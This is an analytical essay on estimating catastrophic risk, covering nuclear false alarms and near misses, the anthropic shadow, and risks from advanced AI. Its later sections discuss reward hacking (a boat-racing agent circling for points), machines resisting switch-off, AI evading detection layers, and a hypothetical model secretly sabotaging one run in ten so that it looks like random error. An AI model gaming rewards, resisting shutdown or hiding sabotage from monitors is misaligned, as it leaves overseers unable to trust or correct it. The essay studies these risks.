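How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on which losses we count. Suppose a new technology would save 2 million lives a year for 20 years, for a total of 40 million, but a failure would kall all 8 billion people alive. If we count only the lives saved and the people killed, the benefit outweighs the risk as long as the chance of failure is below 40 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.5 percent. But human extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Someone who gives 800 billion future lives equal weight, and for simplicity leaves out people alive now, should accept no more than 0.005 percent, or one chance in 20,000. Anyone who thinks no gain can compensate for the end of humanity would accept even less, and might have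 to reject almost every new technology, because no risk is exactly zero.

Refusing to act also carries risks. If geoengineering prevented a climate disaster that had a 1 percent chance of destroying civilization, it would be worth using even if it had a somewhat smaller chance of destroying civilization itself. People therefore need to estimate the risks of both acting and not acting, and fear can distort either estimate.

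Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Yet according to Nautilus, he and Oppenheimer felt they had to continue working on the atomic bomb because German scientists might build one first. Inside Science notes that Germany had mostly given up on the bomb by 1942, the year Teller raised his question, and Germany surrendered two months before the first test. The physicists checked their nuclear calculations with great care, but by the time of the test, the danger that had led them to accept the risk had largely disappeared.

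A risk limit that looks strict for one project can also allow a much larger total risk across many. If 1,000 projects each carried an independent risk of three in a million, Compton's limit, the chance that at least one ended in disaster would be about 0.3 percent. Each team could truthfully say that it had added very little risk, but everyone would be exposed to the total, including people who had no part in any of the decisions.

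People can sometimes avoid the dilemma by getting the benefit another way. Baum gives sustainable design, nuclear fusion power and space colonization as technologies that could improve people's lives without the same risk of catastrophe. Some sustainable design is as cheap as a bicycle, while the other two would be very expensive. Mirror-image drugs made by chemists are another example. Delay can also help if people use it to take measurements, as they did with nitrogen at Oak Ridge. It helps less when a competitor refuses to wait, because a team that stops for safety may leave the experiment to someone less careful.

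## How likely accidental nuclear war has been

Estimates of the probability of accidental nuclear war have to rely on the near misses and on the fact that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nobody can measure by experiment how likely a false alarm is to start a war, as physicists could measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* (1960), the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most. He argued that if enough states made enough weapons, the odds alone meant that some would explode through accident, folly or madness.

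No such explosion happened, but Snow's prediction was conditional. He expected disaster if countries failed to agree on nuclear tests, the arms race sped up, and China and several other states built up stocks of bombs within six years. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all tests except those underground. China tested a bomb in 1964 and the arsenals kept growing, but few other states built bombs. Only some of Snow's conditions were met, so the lack of an explosion that decade does not strictly refute him.

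Snow's failed forecast does count against his confidence. If "certainty" meant a 99 percent chance over ten years, the risk was about 37 percent a year, and ten quiet years are strong evidence against that. A risk of 5 percent a year would still be alarming, but it would have left a 60 percent chance of ten quiet years, so the failed forecast is only weak evidence against it.

Snow's argument depended on disaster being certain if the arms race continued. He admitted that an arms agreement carried risks, but he thought a sane man would not hesitate between a risk and a certainty. If the arms race also carried only a risk, choosing between them would require estimating both risks.

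### What eighty quiet years rule out

If the chance of nuclear war is p every year, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p) to the nth power. Over 80 years, this gives:

| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without a war |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 3.7% | 5% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

If the risk of accidental nuclear war were a constant 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would be about 45 percent, so the absence of one is not surprising. Like the shuttle's 24 safe flights, this record sets only a loose limit on the risk. At 95 percent confidence, 80 years without one rule out only constant risks above roughly 3.7 percent a year.

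The years without a nuclear war help even less in choosing between the smaller risks. Someone who began by thinking annual risks of 1 percent and 0.1 percent equally likely should now think 0.1 percent about twice as likely as 1 percent. The record provides almost no evidence for choosing between 0.1 and 0.01 percent, although 0.1 percent means a war every thousand years on average and 0.01 percent means one every ten thousand.

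The risk has not been constant either. Suppose it was 30 percent in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, and 0.1 percent in every other year. The chance of 80 years without an accidental nuclear war would then be about 65 percent. The average risk would be about 0.5 percent a year, which is far below the risk in 1962 and five times the risk in any other year.

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, complained in 2008 that people used the 63 years since the last world war as a reason to leave nuclear policy alone. He had looked for studies of how often deterrence could be expected to fail and found none. He asked how anyone could reject a change as too risky without knowing the risk of keeping the current policy.

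### From a false alarm to a launch

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated the likelihood of such a war based on how the warning systems work. They define inadvertent war as one in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires what it believes is a counter-attack. Their estimate covers only part of the risk of accidental nuclear war because it excludes unauthorized launches and weapon accidents.

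They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. They gave each input a range of values, then ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges.

The calculation begins with the rate of false alarms. Between 1977 and 1983, NORAD held 43 to 255 missile display conferences a year, a count that evidently excludes the thousands of routine ones. In each of those years, it held either two threat assessment conferences or none. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russian alarms were about as frequent and that the rates had not changed much since.

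Barrett and colleagues next estimated the chance that officers take an alarm to the head of state. No American alarm is known to have got that far. They started by treating every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then adjusted for the record of past alarms. If an event has not occurred in n trials, this method gives it an average probability of 1 ÷ (n + 2). After 60 serious alarms that did not reach the head of state, the chance that the next one does would be 1 in 62, or 1.6 percent.

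They used the same method to estimate the chance that a leader would launch. For calm times they had one relevant case, Boris Yeltsin in 1995, and he did not launch, which gives a probability of one in three. They knew of no comparable case during a crisis, so they treated every probability as equally likely, which averages 50 percent.

A crisis also makes it easier for an alarm to reach a leader. Barrett and colleagues took one crisis in 50 years as the most likely rate and assumed that each would last between 13 and 30 days. In calm times, a serious warning normally requires both satellites and radar to detect an attack. In a crisis, one unexplained signal might be enough if officers could not resolve it in time. The chance that they fail to is:

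e^(−w/y)

Here w is the time available for a decision, y is the average time needed to explain an alarm, and e is about 2.718. If y is 3.5 minutes, the middle of the range, a Russian leader with 16 minutes to respond to land-based missiles would face an unexplained alarm about 1 percent of the time. An American leader with 3.25 minutes to respond to a submarine's missiles would face one about 40 percent of the time. Russian leaders might have no time to respond if a submarine was close to their coast. At the average rate of alarms, each country would have about eight display conferences in a three-week crisis. For an accidental launch to happen, officers would still have to pass an unexplained alarm upwards and the leader would have to decide to fire.

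The average result is a 2 percent chance of inadvertent war each year. The median is lower, at 0.9 percent, because a few very dangerous combinations pull the average up. Ninety percent of the runs fall between 0.02 and 7 percent, or between one war in 5,000 years and one in 14. Roughly half of the average risk comes from calm periods. If leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, the average drops to 1 percent, the median to 0.3 percent, and the 90 percent range to between 0.001 and 5 percent.

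Four inputs most affect the spread of results: the time available for a decision, the yearly number of serious alarms, whether an alarm seems to involve submarines or land-based missiles, and the chance that a leader would fire. Nuclear terrorism matters much less. Barrett and colleagues allowed for a terrorist bomb being mistaken for the start of an attack, but the median rate of such alarms reaching a leader was 0.06 percent a year, compared with 1 percent for ordinary false alarms.

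The frequency of serious alarms has little effect on the calm-period half of the estimate. Suppose the two countries together have two serious alarms a year. Over the 37 years that Barrett and colleagues consider, that makes 74 alarms. None reached a leader, so the estimated chance that the next one will is 1 in 76, and the expected rate of alarms reaching a leader is 2 ÷ 76, or 2.6 percent a year. With ten alarms a year, it is 10 ÷ 372, or 2.7 percent. More alarms mean more chances for one to reach a leader, but each alarm that doesn't is also evidence that the next one won't. Barrett and colleagues noticed part of this effect when they found that halving the rate of alarms does not halve the risk.

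Multiplying 2.7 percent by one third, the chance that a leader fires, gives 0.9 percent a year. The one-third figure comes from a single case and a formula with no information about how presidents behave. If the true chance of firing were 1 in 100, the calm-period risk would be only about 0.03 percent a year. On the other hand, Barrett and colleagues count Yeltsin's alarm when they estimate whether a leader would fire, but apparently not when they estimate how often alarms reach a leader. Counting it in both places would roughly double the calm-period risk.

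They advise readers to give less weight to particular values than to ranges and trends. Even the range reflects only uncertainty about the inputs, not the chance that the model leaves out something important. Ord and colleagues warned that this chance can matter more than the calculated risk. Barrett's later RAND paper, *False Alarms, True Dangers*, describes a broader danger in which a country mistakes an exercise or a malfunction for either a provocation or a nuclear attack.

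The model is more useful for comparing remedies, because many of its uncertain inputs are the same with or without them. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. If only one did so, it would fall to 0.5 percent. Taking both countries' missiles off alert half the time would also lower it to about 0.5 percent. Both remedies carry risks. For example, a country that no longer expected a short-range submarine attack would be more vulnerable to one.

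### Hellman's one percent

Hellman's own estimate starts from political crises rather than false alarms. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains it in four steps for readers without much mathematics:

1. Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba. He counted three such events in 50 years, or 6 percent a year: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe.
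2. The event leads to a crisis. One of the three did, which gives 2 percent a year.
3. Somebody uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis. Hellman put the chance at 10 to 50 percent, which gives 0.2 to 1 percent a year.
4. The fighting grows into full-scale nuclear war. He again used 10 to 50 percent, which gives 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year.

The 1962 crisis is the only trial of steps 3 and 4, and the Americans who managed it disagreed widely about the danger. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about one in a hundred. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because American officials had not known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

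That is a good reason to think Bundy was too confident, but it does not show that the chance was at least 10 percent. Using Bundy's 1 percent in step 3 and 10 percent in step 4 gives 0.002 percent a year. Hellman calls his range a lower bound because it covers only crises over Cuba, but it is a lower bound only if the probabilities he included were not too high.

Hellman later preferred a simpler argument. His *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020) put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1 percent a year, with a range of 0.3 to 3 percent, by ruling out figures ten times higher and ten times lower. Ten percent a year is almost surely too high, because the chance of surviving 60 years of mutual deterrence would then have been less than one in 500. A tenth of a percent seemed too low, because current policies could then continue for about 1,000 years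 before a war.

The argument against a risk of 10 percent a year is stronger than the argument against 0.1 percent. Sixty years without nuclear war are good evidence against the higher figure, but at 0.1 percent a year there would have been a 94 percent chance of avoiding war for that long. Hellman rejects the lower figure because of the crises he has studied and because most of the roughly 1,000 people he informally polled agreed with him, but neither reason firmly rules it out.

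Hellman's 1 percent is close to the median estimate of Barrett and colleagues, but the agreement supports the two figures less than it seems to, because they cover different risks. Barrett and colleagues estimated only wars that begin with a false alarm, while Hellman included deliberate escalation and all other causes. If both figures were right, false alarms would account for nearly all of the danger. The estimates are also not independent, because Barrett and colleagues took their rate of crises from Hellman.

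Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk of nuclear war to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and once a year during the war. With one bullet in six chambers, the risk would be about 1.1 percent a year before the invasion and 17 percent during the war. Even at 17 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for three years would be 58 percent, so three years without one would not prove him wrong.

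A rough estimate of the risk can still be enough for a decision. Hellman points out that a risk of one in a hundred million a year would be acceptable, while at 1 percent a year, a child born today would more likely than not see a nuclear war during an expected 85-year life. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of war over a century would still be almost 10 percent. People who disagree about whether the annual risk is 1 percent or 0.1 percent could therefore still agree on longer decision times.

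### Luck or control?

Near misses contain information that a count of years without nuclear war leaves out, but scholars of nuclear risk disagree about what they show, much as Sagan and the high-reliability theorists do. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, argued in 2017 that they mostly show safeguards working. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks luck played a large part in avoiding war, and a 2014 report he co-wrote for Chatham House, a London research institute, reached the same conclusion. Hellman contrasts the views of two former American defence secretaries. Robert McNamara thought that human fallibility and nuclear weapons would eventually destroy nations, while James Schlesinger expected the United States to need a nuclear deterrent "more or less in perpetuity".

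Finding more near misses would not settle how likely accidental nuclear war has been. Suppose historians know of 50 near misses in 80 years, none of which led to war. At 95 percent confidence, each had at most about a 6 percent chance of leading to war. If the archives reveal another 50, the opportunities for war double, but the limit for each falls to about 3 percent, so the limit on the yearly risk stays at about 3.7 percent.

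To learn more, historians have to judge how close each event came to war. Andrew Bennett, who has written on using case studies to estimate nuclear risk, notes that known lists of close calls are biased and incomplete because governments keep records secret. He thinks a fuller list could help set a lower bound on the risk, but not produce a precise estimate. A list can set that bound only if historians can also say that the events on it had a real chance of ending in war.

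One useful test is whether the outcome would have been the same with someone else on duty. In the false alarm of June 1980 it probably would have been, because any competent officer could have seen that the sensors contradicted the display. Petrov's alarm is harder to judge, because a different officer might have reported an attack, but war would still have required others to act on the report.

The Cuban missile crisis is the best evidence that luck has helped prevent nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers used small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. According to one of its crew, the captain thought that war might have begun and ordered his nuclear torpedo armed before others talked him down. The Americans dropping the charges did not know about the torpedo and could take no precaution against its use, though a defender of the safeguards could argue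 that a submarine carries other officers partly to restrain its captain. On the same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without the permission their orders required. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* groups the potential escalations of the crisis into those caused by incomplete information, by subordinates acting improperly and by missteps, and allows that such close calls might be evidence of how likely deterrence is to fail.

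Tertrais's reading would gain support if the records showed the same checks catching false alarms year after year, whoever was on duty, if false data from unannounced drills never got far up the chain of command, and if faults did not recur after repairs. Pelopidas's reading would gain support from more cases in which someone prevented disaster by breaking the rules, or in which the people in charge never knew of the danger. The nuclear torpedoes became known only forty years after the crisis. If newly opened files keep making old crises look worse, the present lists probably understate the risk.

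Much of the evidence needed to estimate the likelihood is still secret. Barrett and colleagues report that NORAD has not released its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s, and outsiders know less about the Soviet and Russian systems. The public evidence suggests that control was the main reason peacetime false alarms in the United States did not lead to war, and that luck played a larger part in the Cuban crisis, when frightened people met in places where nobody had planned for it.

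### Do survivors underestimate the danger?

Tegmark and Bostrom's warning about unbroken records of survival applies to dangers other than colliders. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate risks from their own history underestimate the deadliest ones, because nobody survives to observe the histories in which those disasters happened. It calls these unobserved histories the anthropic shadow.

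Their simplest example is an enormous volcanic eruption. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 worlds like ours, 500 have no eruption, and humanity survives on 50 of the other 500. People then exist on 550 worlds, and only 50 of those, or 9 percent, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high.

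Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. They expect the bias when an event could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, its probability is uncertain, and scientists estimate its frequency largely from traces on Earth. Other evidence can reduce the bias. For example, astronomers can count asteroids in space instead of relying only on craters.

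Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that no one could look back on a catastrophe that had killed everyone, but denies that this biases estimates from the historical record. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post its author marked "extremely uncertain", also rejects correcting estimates for this supposed bias.

A simple case shows why someone might reject it. Suppose an event that kills everyone has either a 50 percent or a 1 percent chance of happening in some period, and we are alive afterwards. Our chance of surviving was 50 percent if the danger was high and 99 percent if it was low, so our survival favours the low danger by about two to one, just as it would for an observer on another planet. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a firing squad can reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could never have observed his own death.

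A supporter of the correction can reply that we should take our existence as given. Everyone who can look back finds that the event did not happen, whether the danger was high or low, so they learn nothing about the danger from it. The disagreement is about whether a person's own existence counts as evidence, which philosophers have not settled. The firing squad example makes it attractive to reject the correction, because it would be odd for the prisoner to learn nothing from being alive.

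The answer matters less for nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors, than for an event that would kill everyone. If a war left a tenth as many people to look back on it, accepting the correction in full would raise the highest constant annual risk compatible with 80 years without nuclear war from about 3.7 percent to about 6.4 percent. If it left half as many, the limit would be about 4.5 percent.

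## How a well-meant AI system could cause catastrophe

Advanced AI has no record comparable to the decades of alarms and crises that estimates of nuclear risk can draw on. The worry about it began with an argument about what would happen if a machine did exactly what its owner had asked. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave an early version in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960). He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines.

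### Wiener's literal-minded machines

In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of an automatic bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and it fills his warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy. He may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Nothing malfunctions in either case. Wiener concluded that before people start a machine they cannot stop in time, they should make sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it."

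An off switch is not enough, because people also have to know when to press it. Wiener compared this problem to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles falls over because he cannot sense the position of his body. Similarly, operators whose machine handles data faster than they can follow may understand what it did only after it has finished.

He also expected learning machines to take over the button in a push-button war. Programmers would have to train them on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country. Almost sixty years later, when Lowther and McGiffin proposed an American "dead hand", they conceded that such a system could not learn from real nuclear wars.

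Wiener's evidence that machines could outperform their makers was IBM's checkers program. The program gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. It then reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit those that had led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer. Wiener thought this disproved the popular claim that nothing could come out of a machine that had not been put in.

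### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine had no will and, apart from an occasional malfunction, put out only what people had put in. Any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, press coverage had presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who predicted that machines might take control of mankind.

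Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears largely unjustified and accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for man's failings. He preferred a calmer 1952 paper, in which Wiener wrote that the dangers of the machine were those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings".

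The two men disagreed less than they thought. The bottle factory has no will either, and nothing comes out of it that the owner did not put in. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" explain how the trouble could grow, since an order to make bottles implies an order to obtain more glass. His reply is a good answer to anyone who fears a machine with its own desires, and he was right that the blame lies with people, but the factory can still harm its owner by following his instructions.

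Samuel's claim in his reply that programmers specify a machine's intentions in advance also fits modern AI models poorly. Training sets billions of numbers in these models, and nobody picks them individually. Samuel's own program had already set its weights this way on a small scale.

Researchers now call Wiener's problem "value alignment". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) points out that most technical work on it deals with one person instructing one machine. A society also has to decide whose purposes count, because a factory that does exactly what its owner wants may still poison the neighbours.

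### The paperclip argument, premise by premise

*TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, credits the mathematician I. J. Good with the next step. In 1966 he added the danger that a machine might improve itself rapidly until people lost control of it. Bostrom's paperclip machine combines this with Wiener's literal-mindedness. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Engineers can build a machine far better than people at making plans and carrying them out.
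2. Such a machine could have almost any goal. Intelligence does not by itself make it care about people.
3. Its developers mistakenly give it a goal that leaves out something people need, such as making as many paperclips as possible.
4. Whatever its goal, the machine is more likely to reach it if it keeps running, keeps the goal unchanged and acquires more energy and materials.
5. People need the same energy and materials, and may try to switch the machine off.
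6. The machine is capable enough to win this conflict.

It follows that the machine takes what people need to live. Bostrom calls the second premise the orthogonality thesis and the fourth instrumental convergence.

The second premise says only that a brilliant machine with a foolish goal is possible, which is easy to accept, because a programmer could make a strong chess program try to lose by reversing one sign. Whether anyone would build such a machine depends on the third premise. An obvious precaution is to set a limit. Bostrom considered a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips. It could never be certain that it had counted correctly, so if its only goal were to succeed, it would always have a reason to build another inspection device, even to raise its confidence from 99.999 to 99.9999 percent. It would stop if its goal also took downsides into account, but the developers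 would then face the original difficulty of listing every downside that matters.

The original story also now seems dated, because a language model asked for paperclips can work out that the user does not want to be killed in the process. But a system can understand a request without having been trained to fulfil it. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players. Researchers call getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure "reward hacking". A more knowledgeable program might realize that its designers wanted it to race, but still circle the lagoon because that earned more points.

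The fourth premise fits some systems better than others. A program that answers one question and stops has little use for more electricity, but an AI agent working for months on an open-ended task might have a lot of use for it. Wiener saw a related difficulty in wanting a machine to be both intelligent and obedient. He compared this to slavery in ancient Rome, where a clever Greek slave must often have ended up directing a less intelligent master.

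The first and last premises are the most doubtful. Walsh's planning permissions and Vermeer's physical obstacles count against them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer in *AI Survival Stories* that a single superintelligence may not be necessary, and that millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities might be enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. That makes the first premise easier to satisfy, but the sixth then requires the systems to act together, or at least not to obstruct each other.

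### A wrong goal or a malfunction

The paperclip machine causes a disaster while working perfectly, but an AI system could also cause one by malfunctioning, which Samuel set aside as infrequent. An agent running a chemical plant might handle a valve correctly a thousand times and then open it at the wrong moment, for reasons unrelated to any goal.

Random mistakes and a consistently wrong goal need different remedies. If a system gives the right answer 7 times out of 10 and its mistakes are independent, its operators can run it 11 times, take the majority answer, and be right about 92 percent of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the system consistently pursues the wrong goal, because all 11 runs will agree on a wrong answer.

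Harm from a system that pursues the wrong goal can still be called an accident, because the people who built and ran the system did not want the harm, though the word is odd for a system that may also resist correction. *TASRA* likewise sorts most AI risks by what a technology's creators intended and whether the technology serves those intentions, and Martin's classification is consistent with this.

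The other answer is that the catastrophe stopped being an accident when the machine began to work against its operators. Unlike a burnt-out chip, a capable AI system might look for the one alarm that nobody has tested. Engineers would then learn little about how often a safeguard fails against an opponent from measuring how often it fails by chance. Critch and Tsimerman's classification by intent fits this view.

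The first answer seems right for assigning blame, but someone designing safeguards should use the second. Cappelen and his colleagues borrow the "Swiss cheese" model from accident prevention. Each layer of protection has holes, and disaster happens only when the holes line up. They describe four layers. Scientific barriers may keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If both fail, the AI's goals may be harmless, or people may reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each layer had an independent 50 percent chance of failing, all four would fail about 6 percent of the time.

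A system with harmful goals has a reason to evade detection, so the failure of the third layer weakens the fourth. If detection failed 90 percent of the time against such a system, the total would rise from 6 to about 11 percent. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this dependence by assuming, when they estimate each layer's reliability, that the earlier layers have failed. They also argue that more powerful systems need more reliable oversight, and that there are limits to how reliable people can make it.

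### Measuring how models fail

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They did the research in an Anthropic fellowship programme in summer 2025. The title refers to co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's earlier suggestion that the more intelligent something is, the less well a single goal describes its behaviour.

They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

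error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much the answers differ from run to run. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the model always fails in the same way, and a value of 1 means all its errors are inconsistent.

The simplest version scores a correct action as 1 and any failure as 0. A model that acts correctly in 7 runs out of 10 averages 0.7. That is 0.3 short of a perfect score, so its squared bias is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Its variance, which measures inconsistency, is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The total error is 0.30, and inconsistency accounts for 70 percent of it.

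| Correct runs out of 10 | Squared bias | Variance | Share of error from inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 0, with the same failure each time | 1 | 0 | 0% |

For multiple-choice questions Hägele and colleagues used a finer measure based on the probabilities a model gives to each option, so that a model which spreads its wrong answers around counts as inconsistent. The tasks were:

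- GPQA and MMLU, which are multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge.
- SWE-bench, in which an AI agent repairs real software and automatic tests check the repair.
- Questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.
- An artificial task in which small models learned to imitate a program descending step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical bowl.

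They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. All of these models can reason, meaning they write out intermediate steps before answering.

The clearest result was that failures became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also split the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was still clearly less consistent, although accuracy was about the same. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

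Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall, and on easy questions their remaining mistakes were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their consistency fell or stayed about the same, though this trend was noisy. In the bowl task, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to stay on course.

Averaging several attempts by o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts but did not change bias. For the 7-in-10 model, averaging ten independent runs would cut variance from 0.21 to 0.021 but leave squared bias at 0.09, so inconsistency would make up only 19 percent of the remaining error. An agent acting in the world often cannot average its attempts, because it cannot undo an action such as deleting a file or opening a valve and then try again.

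### Would advanced AI fail like a factory or like an enemy?

Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect future AI systems to sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour. They think steady pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. One reason they give is that small errors build up. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and cannot correct itself has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

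The measure is a weak basis for the forecast. When answers are scored right or wrong, the share of error from inconsistency on a single question always equals the success rate. If a model succeeds with probability p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, and variance makes up a fraction p of that total. A model that succeeds 99 times in 100 is therefore 99 percent "incoherent" on that question, though most people would call it dependable.

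RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, complains that the technical meaning of "incoherence" is uninteresting and that the paper switches between it and the ordinary meaning. He thinks no result from the experiments could have justified conclusions about future alignment. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR uses "incoherence", while the full paper uses the narrower "error-incoherence".

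Sohl-Dickstein defended the approach to critics, saying he expects simple measurements, tracked as models grow, to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments. One critic described a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, and asked whether its huge "incoherence" should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would be a much better position to be in. He is right if that tiny bias holds in every situation that matters, but a small average error on test questions does not show how the model would behave in situations the tests left out.

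More fundamentally, the choice of tasks meant that the study could not show whether a badly stated goal is the greater danger. Every main task had a correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that none involved a seriously misstated goal, so the study measured how reliably models pursue a well-stated one. They split bias into the model's departure from its training goal and that goal's departure from what people intended. If developers state the goal badly, they write, the second part could come to dominate the error as models improve. Wiener's bottle factory fails in this way. Hägele and colleagues conclude that research on reward hacking and misstated goals has become relatively more important.

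The method could also misclassify a hidden aim as random error. Suppose a model deliberately sabotages one run in ten, choosing the run unpredictably so that nobody notices a pattern. Its scores would look like those of an honest model that fails by accident in one run in ten, and the method would attribute 90 percent of the error to variance in both cases. There is no evidence that the tested models did this, but finding out would require a different kind of test, such as looking for what the failures have in common.

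It is also unclear why models fail less consistently when they reason for longer. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the paper's conclusion. When Hägele and colleagues instructed models to think for longer, most became slightly more consistent. This suggests that length alone does not cause the inconsistency, and that an unusually long answer is often a sign that the model has got lost. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the paper's main observation but argues that the paper treats at least three kinds of failure as one, though each has its own cause and remedy.

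Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. Only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system could behave amount to steadily pursuing one goal, so we should not expect to get such a system without considerable effort. But AI companies are making that effort. Only a tiny fraction of possible programs play good chess, and people have written many of them. A reader of RobertM's post found the premise absurd because the industry is competing to build models that stay coherent over longer tasks. Companies have since released models that are more capable than any in the study and can complete much longer tasks. The trend might still hold for the hardest tasks these models attempt, but someone would have to repeat the measurements to know.

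Even if most failures are erratic, the rare consistent ones could do more damage. Suppose 990 of 1,000 failures are random slips that cost $1,000 each, and the other 10 happen because a system persistently pursues a wrong goal and cost $1 million each. The slips cost $990,000 in total, and the other 10 failures cost $10 million. Erratic failures can still be dangerous. The chip that turned zeros into twos in June 1980 had no goal, and in a tightly coupled system one random action at the wrong moment can be enough to cause a catastrophe.

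The study gives reasonable evidence that 2025 models failed in inconsistent ways on long tasks with clear answers. This is a good reason to prepare for industrial accidents, but only a weak reason to worry less about AI systems having the wrong goals.

### When people supply the goals

The paperclip argument assumes that the machine itself plans and has ambitions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly looks for three properties in a dangerous AI system: advanced capability, the ability to plan towards goals, and an understanding of how power would help it reach them. Human organizations such as companies and armies already have the last two. They make long-term plans, gather resources and resist attempts to close them down. An AI system without any aims could supply the capability they lack, so a catastrophe might happen before machines can plan for themselves.

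The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, had no aims of its own. The people behind it chose the target and planned the attack. An AI system without aims could also do harm if the people in charge want to seize power, which would be misuse. But it could cause an accident if an organization with good intentions uses a bad measure of success. Suppose a defence ministry asks an AI system where to move its forces and judges the answers by simulated battles, much as Wiener feared. The system answers each question and stops. Officers follow its advice because earlier advice scored well, until a rival government sees the deployments as preparation for an attack and strikes first.

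An organization can also remove much of the inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues measured by discarding nonsensical answers, running the system again and keeping whatever scores best. This reduces variance, as averaging did with o4-mini. But if the score is wrong, the bias remains, and the organization ends up with a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal.

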